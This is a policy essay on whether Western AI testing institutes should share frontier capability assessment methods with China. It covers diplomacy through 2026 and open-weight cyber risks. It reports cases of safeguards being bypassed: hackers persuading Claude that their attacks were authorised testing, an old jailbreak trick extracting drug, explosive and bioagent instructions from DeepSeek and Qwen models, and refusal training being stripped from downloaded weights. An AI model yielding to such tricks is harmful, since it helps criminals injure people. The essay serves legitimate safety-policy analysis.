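# Does engaging China on frontier AI capability assessment serve Western security interests?

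## What is being assessed, who would share it, and how the talks stand

Frontier capability assessment is the testing of the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. AI companies test their own models, and several governments run institutes that also test them. Most of the leading models come from the United States and China, but the two countries' testers have little official contact, and Western governments and researchers disagree about whether to share their methods with Chinese bodies. Supporters expect sharing to bring earlier warning of danger and to produce a safety floor, meaning a minimum of testing and safeguards that every leading developer meets, whatever its country. Opponents fear that sharing would give away knowledge that makes models stronger and would raise the standing of rival laboratories,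 in return for promises that nobody can check. The dispute became more practical on 10 November 2026, when the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

### One test, from threat to threshold

An assessment method is everything a tester needs to run such a test: an account of the threat, a set of tasks, a way to draw out the model's best performance, a scoring rule and a threshold for concern. Suppose, as a typical case, that an institute wants to know whether a model would let a small criminal gang break into the network of a mid-sized company.

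Specialists start by writing down who the attackers are, what they can already do and where they get stuck. For example, a gang may be able to buy stolen passwords but not to spread from one infected machine to the rest of the network. A model that writes convincing fake emails would help it little, but one that moves through a network unaided would help it a great deal, so the test should measure how well a model does that.

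Engineers then build the tasks. They set up a copy of a company network on isolated computers, with a flawed web server, two dozen staff machines and a file server holding a planted string of characters that the model has to retrieve. Since the string exists nowhere else, a correct answer shows that the model reached the file server. The engineers also mark stages along the way so that an incomplete attack earns partial credit. They keep the layout private because a model trained on the solution would score well without having the skill.

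The next step is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and extra training to bring out what the model can do. A tester who types the task into an ordinary chat window will mostly see the model fail or refuse. Testers therefore connect the model to a command line and standard security software, let it keep notes, give it hours of computing time and, where the developer agrees, use a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. If the model still fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have lacked the skill to bring it out, in which case more patient criminals may succeed later.

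The testers run the attack ten times, and the model retrieves the string in three. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 11 to about 60 per cent. The rate for a single attempt also understates the danger, because a gang can try more than one company. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Even if all ten test attempts had failed, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 26 per cent.

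The last part is the threshold, the score at which somebody has to act. The institute might decide beforehand that one complete, unaided break-in in ten attempts means the developer must add safeguards before release. Setting the threshold is a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, so two governments could run the same test, get the same score and reach opposite decisions.

### Who could exchange methods

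The obvious American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It has also tested Chinese models, and it needs no permission to do so when they are open-weight, meaning the developer lets anyone download the trained parameters. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, dates from late 2023 and does similar work, often with access to models before companies release them.

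China has no exact equivalent of the Western institutes. Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a counterpart in February 2025, but it is a network of universities, state research bodies and laboratories. A separate authority, the internet regulator, runs the compulsory review of public chatbots, which deals largely with forbidden content. Among CnAISDA's members, the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has done some of the most visible work on frontier risks. It also builds its own models, so a Western institute that sent it a test would be sending the test to a developer.

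Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China also test their models throughout development, and they know more than any government about eliciting a model's best performance. So far these companies have had no visible place in the official talks. Manoj Harjani, a researcher on AI governance in Singapore, pointed to that absence when Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, asked analysts what the two governments' plans lacked.

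### Forms of engagement

People who argue over "engaging China" often have different activities in mind, and the activities carry very different risks.

The mildest form of engagement is stating shared concerns. Two governments declare that a danger exists, or that humans must keep control of some decision, without exchanging information about tests. Exchanging general practice goes further, with testers explaining how they work, for instance that they attach tools to the model, repeat each attempt many times and test before release. In the company network example, the American side would describe its procedure but not share the network.

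Sharing test tools or items means handing over the software or the tasks. The British institute has published its software for running tests, Inspect, since 2024, so a Chinese developer can already download it, but training a model on a task such as the simulated network ruins it as a test. Exchanging results means passing on scores, perhaps without the method, and the receiver has to decide whether to believe them. In joint testing, staff from both sides run an agreed test together, or each side runs it on its own models and they compare results. The American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. American and Chinese government testers have never publicly run a joint test.

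Some Chinese scholars want to go beyond declarations. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected their proposals in May 2026 and warned that they do not represent government policy. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thought a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises on AI-related risks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University asked for a mutual exchange of evaluation methods and red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Cai made this conditional, saying China would refuse to be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone.

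### What counts as a Western security interest

Western security interests include at least five aims. One is to prevent disasters that cross borders, since a pathogen designed with help from a Chinese model would kill people in Europe as readily as in Asia. A second is to keep a technical lead. Bessent called this "of utmost importance" during the Beijing summit in May (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*), and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. A third is to protect secrets, such as which attacks Western defenders cannot yet stop, because a rival could exploit them without building a better model. A fourth is to avoid conflict through misjudgement. Xiao warned that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A fifth is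 to hold allies together, since Britain and others contribute to the testing and would object to a US-Chinese bargain that bound them without consulting them.

These aims conflict. If CAISI gave the simulated network and its elicitation tools to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the next Chinese model might be safer, but the laboratory would also learn how American testers get the most out of a model. If CAISI gave nothing, it would keep its methods secret, but American officials would know less about how their counterparts judge danger and would be more likely to misread them in a crisis. The lead gives time for careful testing, but a rival afraid of falling behind has a reason to skip tests, and Cai argued that each side's search for security through technological advantage may leave both less secure. Whether engagement serves Western security interests therefore depends on its form and on how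 one ranks the aims.

### The official talks, 2023 to 2026

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Chinese and American officials signed the same declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Later that month, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to open a dialogue between their governments. Analysts at Fudan University trace the present talks to that meeting.

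The American and Chinese delegations that met in Geneva in May 2024 were poorly matched. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a National Security Council director and a State Department envoy for emerging technology led the American side, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a team of technical experts facing political and foreign policy officials. The two sides also seem to have wanted different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Chinese officials treated the meeting as one pillar of a steadier relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans treated it as specialised work on risk. Analysts also disagree about the subject of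 the meeting, which Brookings describes as military applications and Fudan as AI risks and global governance.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

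President Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Bessent told reporters that the governments would draw up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models from non-state actors, and that talks might start within four to eight weeks. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue, but its statement, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no agenda or date. The talks took four months to begin. Before they did, Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the officials to settle little beyond basic terms, such as what a frontier model is.

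Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, less than two weeks after US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of distillation, the training of models on the outputs of stronger ones. Bessent announced afterwards that the two countries now had an AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. The official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in one sentence at the end of a text about trade. Four days later a commerce ministry spokesperson, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), described the session as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. The AI talks had thus moved from the diplomats who held them in 2024 to economic officials on both sides, though neither group runs tests itself.

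Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. The two governments published almost matching paragraphs, reprinted together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), that describe a dialogue on risks and benefits, a channel for reporting incidents, and another exchange "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese. The White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's name for AI. It said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. Neither government's paragraph mentions model testing. Three days after the visit ended, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson repeated China's willingness to keep talking and stressed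 the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

Testing first became a public part of the talks in Bessent's speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", which is general practice in the terms defined above. He promised no tools, test items or results, and he described the exchange as something he expected, but the incident channel as something both sides had agreed. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not mention exchanging testing practices.

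Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). In the Xinhua report, republished as Xiong's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump names super intelligence, after farm products and energy, as an area for cooperation. The report contains nothing about testing, the incident channel or a further round. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent listed an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement among the trip's main achievements. This goes further than the Xinhua report's general phrase about human control. In the same interview,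 Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he did not return to the exchange on testing.

Chinese officials have confirmed the dialogue, the incident channel, the plan for a November exchange and the principle of human control. They have not publicly confirmed the exchange on testing, the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent described in May, or the understanding on military operations. These omissions may mean little, since official Chinese readouts are short and scholars such as Xiao and Cai have themselves asked for exchanges on evaluation. But so far the only source for the promise to compare testing practice is one American minister.

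As of 5 December, there were no public reports that the November round had taken place. Officials may think the Shenzhen summit served the same purpose, though neither government has said so. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

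## The case for sharing assessment methods with China

Supporters of sharing argue mostly from Western self-interest. A dangerous model that a Chinese laboratory builds or releases can harm people in Europe and America. Chinese developers will keep approaching the frontier whether or not Western testers talk to them, and they will catch more dangers before release if they have better testing methods. If all of this is true, a Western institute protects its own public by helping a Chinese laboratory test well.

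Most of the people who make this case work in think tanks and universities. They include Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz make a more ambitious version of the case in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress. All of them think the two governments can start without trusting each other. They disagree about how much to exchange and whether the talks should also cover the speed of AI development.

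### Harm that crosses borders

Some AI failures do only local damage. *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that malfunctions in Shenzhen, which Chinese regulators can deal with. But a model that makes it easy to design a pathogen or automate cyberattacks endangers people everywhere. Economists call such damage an externality. Whoever causes it bears only part of the harm, and so tends to take too little care.

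Harm can also spread through trade. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang's point that a cyberattack shutting down much of Chinese manufacturing would hurt the world economy much as the Covid pandemic did.

Analysts warier of Beijing also accept the premise. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), the worldwide spread of advanced Chinese systems is a growing threat to American security, however large the American lead.

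### An open-weight model in the hands of a gang

Open-weight models support the premise most clearly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes jointly tested its hacking skills and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their main test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

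Suppose a small gang in a third country, with ordinary computing skills, downloads such an open-weight model. If the gang were renting a closed model, the developer could notice the pattern of requests, close the account, repair the safeguard or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little, because anyone with the weights can often undo it. The gang may not even have to do this itself. Alger (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", and that users had downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days, though most of those users are presumably not criminals.

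If each attack succeeds one time in ten and the gang tries twenty small companies, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The one-in-ten rate comes from a single success in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent. Even at 2 per cent, the gang would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a full run on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model. At that price twenty runs would cost $920, though Kimi K3 may cost more to run.

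These sums are based on easy targets. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms. Its designers deliberately included a route for the attacker, who starts with a foothold inside. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems on its own.

Real gangs have already done something similar. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED story, describes four groups that left their systems open on the web, where the security company CrowdStrike studied them. One group targeted health care bodies in Argentina and compromised at least 15 organisations. The groups also hit government targets in Brazil and Colombia. They used DeepSeek's open-weight models but relied more on Anthropic's Claude, a closed American model, often persuading it that the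 work was authorised security testing. Cisco's Talos researchers, cited in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), also found hackers using mostly closed models. Their evidence came partly from machines running American coding tools, so it can't be used to determine how common open models are among hackers.

Chinese open-weight models are therefore one source of the danger but, on present evidence, not the largest. This weakens the case for sharing assessment methods more for 2026 than for later years. Anthropic can cut off a gang it discovers using its models, but nobody can recall a downloaded model, and that difference matters more as open models improve. AISI found that in mid-2026 the best Chinese open models trailed the best closed models in hacking skill by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

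Supporters care so much about tests because it is too late to act once an open-weight model is published, and only the Chinese developer and its regulators are in a position to act before then. If they test the model carelessly and conclude that it is harmless, no later Western measure can undo the mistake.

### Chinese progress without Western help

The second premise is that Chinese developers will reach dangerous capabilities anyway. GLM-5.2, released in June, reached step 11 of the simulated attack on average, and Kimi K3 got six steps further about a month later. Sheehan (2026) adds in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power than their American rivals. The American government seems to agree. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't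 pause" (Center for American Progress).

American export controls on chips may well slow Chinese laboratories, but they can stay in place while testers talk, and the Carnegie authors want them to. Sheehan would walk out of any talks in which Chinese officials offered safety measures only in return for chips, and Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejects the same trade. The argument for sharing assumes only that refusing to discuss testing would not hold Chinese developers back. That assumption would fail if test methods contained knowledge that helps make models stronger, because withholding them would then slow a rival a little. This is one of the main points on which supporters and opponents of sharing disagree.

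### Why better methods would mean better tests

Sheehan considers shared approaches to testing for dangerous new capabilities one of the most valuable possible results of the talks, because technical research on frontier safety is well established in the United States and newer in China. *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay by Christina Knight and Scott Singer, attributes the difference to Chinese regulators' long focus on forbidden content, which gave companies much more practice testing models for unwelcome opinions than for help with weapons.

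Knight and Singer give the wet-lab proxy study as an example of a method worth discussing. It measures whether a model helps people do laboratory work. Exam questions are the simplest test of a model's biological knowledge, but a high score does not show that its advice would get a beginner through a real procedure. In a proxy study, researchers recruit people with different levels of training and give some of them the model and others only the published literature. Everyone then attempts a harmless procedure that resembles a dangerous one, in a controlled laboratory. If the people with the model work faster or make fewer mistakes, the model is helping them. Testers can explain how to choose the harmless procedure, divide the groups and keep the laboratory safe without revealing how they coax answers from a model or which facts would matter to a weapon maker.

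Knight and Singer would keep those last two things secret, which is a problem for their own argument. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, so elicitation techniques are among the most useful things a Chinese laboratory could learn, yet supporters mostly do not want to share them. Sharing other methods would still bring some benefit. AISI made no special effort at elicitation when it tested GLM-5.2, and said its results probably understated the model's capabilities slightly, but it still found that the model matched closed models only a few months older. Realistic tasks, long runs and repeated attempts can evidently reveal a good deal about what a model can do, and testers can explain these methods in general terms.

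In borderline cases, Sheehan suggests weighing what a technique adds to safety against what it adds to capability. A technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving to an adversary. These figures are illustrative, because there is no common unit for safety and capability, and whoever does the weighing would have to judge each technique separately.

Supporters also point to the Cold War, when American scientists shared with the Soviet Union ways of preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Castro recalls that the two countries' laboratories worked together on securing nuclear material and making reactors safe. An accident or theft on the Soviet side would have endangered Americans too, and the same reasoning applies to AI. The technology is less comparable, because a better lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful,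 whereas a better way of drawing out a model's skills might help in building the next one. MacCarthy and Schonander, who cite Soviet-American work on verifying arms control, concede that the parallel is incomplete.

### Would China test properly anyway?

One objection is that China needs no help because its own interests will make it test. There is decent evidence that it has the motive. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party's core interest is staying in power, and that a rogue AI which caused nationwide chaos would threaten it. In October, Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, because it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the Chinese government had proposed a week earlier to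 ban the export of AI technology that generates malware. Both Moonshot and the government seem to have acted for their own reasons.

Moonshot needs skill as well as a motive to keep its promise, though. It has to know where the frontier of hacking ability lies and how far a determined user could push its model, and a good assessment measures both. Testing is still necessary after removing the data, because Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills and breaking into software is largely a matter of programming.

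Self-interest also gives Moonshot and the Chinese state little reason to prevent the harm at issue. A break-in at an Argentine clinic does them very little harm, however carefully they guard against chaos in China. According to the Center for American Progress paper, the Party also probably sees a reckless American laboratory as the greatest danger, since it believes it has its own developers under control. If this is right, Beijing has more reason to learn about American models than to examine Chinese ones closely.

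The objection still has some force, because Western help adds less as Chinese laboratories do more by themselves. Very weak laboratories would also gain little, and Knight and Singer accept that cooperation is only as valuable as the technical capacity both sides bring to it. Sharing is most valuable if Chinese developers are willing to test and moderately good at it but still lack experience. Supporters think Chinese developers fit this description, and cite the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which evaluated 18 models across seven kinds of extreme risk in 2025. According to Singer, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thought its results were similar to his own company's. However, the argument depends on what Chinese companies do more widely, which one laboratory's work does not prove.

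### What talks reveal about China

Some former American officials favour talks as a way to learn about China, a benefit that does not depend on Chinese tests improving. At an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026, Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that Chu wanted Americans to learn about Chinese successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and mentioned exploiting the vulnerabilities.

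Talks add little, however, to what outsiders already know about Chinese advances. Western testers published measurements of Kimi K3 a week after its launch, and learned more about its abilities that way than a Chinese official was likely to tell them. Chinese laboratories also publish papers, including on their own safety tests. Talks are no better for uncovering secrets. An official who knows of an unreleased military model will not mention it to the Americans, so finding it is a job for intelligence agencies.

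Conversation can, however, show how well the other side understands a danger. Sheehan argues that Americans cannot simply believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk seriously, but that dialogue often makes it clear whether the other side has thought hard about it. Suppose an American tester asks how many times Chinese testers repeat each task, who set the threshold and what happened the last time a model crossed it. Someone who has done the work can answer and will probably have questions in return, while someone with only a prepared statement will struggle. Readers cannot ask a paper follow-up questions, and an intercepted message may not address the point at all.

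The method is limited because it tests the delegation and not the laboratories, and a government can send its best people. It also works badly if the wrong people attend. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who understand model testing are not the people who can make decisions. Unofficial meetings already provide part of the same knowledge. According to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, its experts and those of the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of Track II talks on AI and security since 2019 and produced three reports on terminology. Official talks can add the views of people who would have to act in a crisis.

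Chinese officials would learn from American ones too. The American delegation may also have little to offer in return, because an executive order of June 2026 classifies the government's benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities.

Chu and Sheehan want this knowledge for conflicting purposes. Sheehan hopes that each side will stop assuming the worst about the other, which would ease some of the pressure to race, while Chu wants an advantage over a rival. If Chinese officials suspect that the Americans are looking for weak points, they will say less, and neither purpose will be served. The argument justifies technical conversations between people who run tests, which is close to the exchange of general practice that Bessent described in November, but it does not by itself justify handing over any assessment method, since people can ask questions without sharing their tools.

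### How far to go, and whether to discuss pace

Supporters disagree about how much to do together. Castro supports joint red-team exercises with strict protection for intellectual property and wants researchers to compare their evaluation tools, but sees no need for common rules. Singer would start with talks on how to organise red teams, with American developers helping to decide what officials can safely say.

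Xiao goes further on common practice, seeing room for the two countries to converge on evaluation methods, expectations for testing before release and responsible release practices, and proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, adds that experts in the Track II talks share many of the same worries whatever their politics. But Xiao also asks Washington to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue, and a scholar at Fudan University writes that China cannot accept one country's unilateral test results as an international standard. The British and American report on Kimi K3 could easily look like an attempt to set such a standard. Chinese supporters therefore want a say in what counts as a good test, while most Western supporters mainly want Chinese laboratories to test better.

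The sharpest disagreement is about the pace of AI development. Knight and Singer say that working with Beijing on risks does not mean slowing innovation. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, say the two countries are not ready to slow down but have plenty to talk about. Conner, Murphy and Fritz think that leaves out the most important subject, because research on keeping powerful models under human control is falling behind the models and needs more time. They wanted American officials to ask their Chinese counterparts directly whether Beijing would consider ways of slowing development if a serious danger appeared.

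The Center for American Progress paper, written on 10 September before the New York meeting, proposed five results for the September talks. The two governments would set up a "red phone" for urgent AI dangers. They would also define what counts as a "genuine security threat" as opposed to mere competition, a distinction taken from a post by China's state broadcaster. A working group would compare how each country uses tests and restrictions to control the pace, and look into a Chinese suggestion of joint testing. Both governments would declare that research on alignment and control, meaning ways to make models do what people intend and to limit the damage when they don't, should be public. Finally, Trump and Xi would issue a joint statement of concern.

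Of these, the September meetings produced the incident channel and a promise of another exchange. They produced no public definition of a security threat and no commitment to publish research, and there was no public sign that the delegations had discussed pace.

The Center for American Progress proposal on publishing takes the argument from self-interest furthest. It would have American laboratories publish their control research even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers might build it into open-weight models downloaded worldwide. The proposal is limited to alignment and control, and it acknowledges that China's record of taking foreign technology justifies caution elsewhere. The reasoning is strongest for techniques that only make a model easier to control, and weaker for test items such as a simulated network, which developers could spoil by training on them.

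Pacing would also require a much deeper exchange of assessment methods than Sheehan or Singer has in mind. To slow down when models become dangerous, both governments would need to agree on a test, a threshold and some reason to believe each other's scores. Laboratories can learn from discussing good practice without agreeing on any of these. Pacing would also depend on incentives. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one.

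## The case against: recognition, bargaining and misplaced trust

Opponents of sharing mostly accept that a dangerous Chinese model could harm people in the West, but they doubt that Beijing would use an exchange of assessment methods to prevent the harm. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, made this argument in *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, March 2024), two months before the Geneva talks. They wrote that cooperation with Beijing should be "earned, not assumed".

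Some opponents of engagement argue that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a zero-sum military and commercial contest, and so will turn whatever it receives to its own advantage. They cite the theft of reactor designs from the American company Westinghouse, and say Beijing has behaved no better on public health and climate, where every country gains if all cooperate. They expect the same on AI safety. They predicted that Beijing would trade a show of safety cooperation for looser restrictions on American technology and data, and that it would help write agreements that held American companies back, break those agreements, and then ask for further concessions in return for complying.

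The claim that AI is purely a contest is the weakest part of this argument, since some of the dangers threaten both countries. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under Biden, makes the fullest recent version of the opponents' case in his essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He accepts that the two countries share an interest in keeping certain models away from terrorists, but thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, stresses the shared interest instead. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports him saying that the Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans do. Both men could be right, because a government can fear an accident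 and still fear losing the race more.

Few opponents reject all talks with China. McGuire wants a dialogue confined to safety. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomes regular talks and a crisis line in *AI Dialogue with China* but warns against signing any agreement. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg take the hardest line in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), calling multilateral AI governance "a diversion at best" and urging Washington to deny China and its allies as much AI capability as possible. Congress is split as well. In September, 26 House Democrats called for AI diplomacy with China (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026).

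Opponents raise four main objections to sharing assessment methods. Sharing might leak knowledge that makes Chinese models stronger, and Western testers might be unable to check what Chinese bodies told them in return. Treating a Chinese laboratory as a fellow tester would raise its standing. Beijing could also demand looser chip controls in exchange for talking about safety. The last two objections would remain even if nothing leaked and every Chinese score were accurate.

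### What a Chinese laboratory gains as a peer

A laboratory gains little standing when Western institutes test its model without its help. In the British and American report on Kimi K3, for example, Moonshot AI was only the subject of a test. A laboratory could gain more from a joint test. Suppose CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory agreed on a set of tasks, ran them on models from both countries and published the scores under both names. The Chinese laboratory could then show foreign customers a safety result that carried the American government's name. A health ministry with no testers of its own might rely on that result alone when choosing a model for its hospitals.

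There is good evidence that Beijing wants this kind of trust. China's internet regulator published a new AI safety framework in September 2025, written partly in the vocabulary of Western safety researchers. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, points to the expert commentary issued with the framework. According to that commentary, one purpose is to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" so that Chinese AI can expand abroad.

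Colville also thinks China's safety practices fall short of its reputation. In late 2025 the journal *Nature* published an opinion piece urging other countries to join China's efforts on AI governance. Colville and his colleagues then tried an old trick for getting around safeguards on DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Both models gave them instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological agent. OpenAI had long since blocked the same trick and closed the researchers' accounts. A few attempts by journalists on older models are not an assessment, but they show that a government can win praise for its rules while its companies' safeguards remain weak.

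It is less clear that recognition helps Chinese companies sell models. A joint report from committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November, finds that American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, perform well and are easy to adapt. The chairmen compare this with the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The chairmen present this as a warning about dependence, but it also suggests that many buyers give little weight to official opinions of a supplier. Buyers who ignored a warning would probably not have cared much about an endorsement. Recognition should matter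 more to ministries, banks and hospitals, which have to justify their choices.

Recognition might also help a Chinese body resist sanctions. In 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, the company that makes GLM-5.2, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply most American technology to anyone on that list. If CAISI treated CnAISDA as its counterpart, Chinese diplomats and Washington lobbyists could ask why the United States sanctions an institution whose network it works with on safety. The argument is plausible but so far only a forecast, and De la Bruyère and Picarsic, McGuire, and Dodge and Hochberg give no example of a Chinese organisation that has escaped sanctions through safety work.

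How much standing an exchange confers depends on its form. Joint results under two governments' names would give a Chinese company a good deal of marketing material, while officials explaining how often they repeat a test would give it none.

Western governments can also attach conditions. Washington could keep CAISI's name off any joint publication, choose counterparts that are not on the Entity List, and agree to publish together only after a Chinese laboratory had let outsiders repeat its tests. These terms would apply the FDD article's demand that China earn cooperation, although the article does not specify what China would have to do. Colville similarly wants China to take part but not lead, and wants outsiders to judge it by how its models perform.

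Conditions have limits, because Washington cannot control how Chinese state media describe a meeting. But Beijing made little effort to gain prestige from the New York talks in September, and its official summary barely linked them to AI. Beijing gave far more ceremony to an organisation of its own.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization and the standards bodies

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the audience that a handful of countries or companies could not govern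 AI. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Venezuela and Ethiopia as founders. It reports that WAICO is outside the UN system and that Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

Dodge and Hochberg believe WAICO will rival the British and American institutes that have organised Western model testing since 2023. They think Beijing is using the language of cooperation to build a structure in which it sets the rules. They add that a country slightly behind the leader gains from such a body if the body spreads the leader's technology and slows the leader with regulation. If they are right, working with Chinese testers would lend Western credibility to a competitor.

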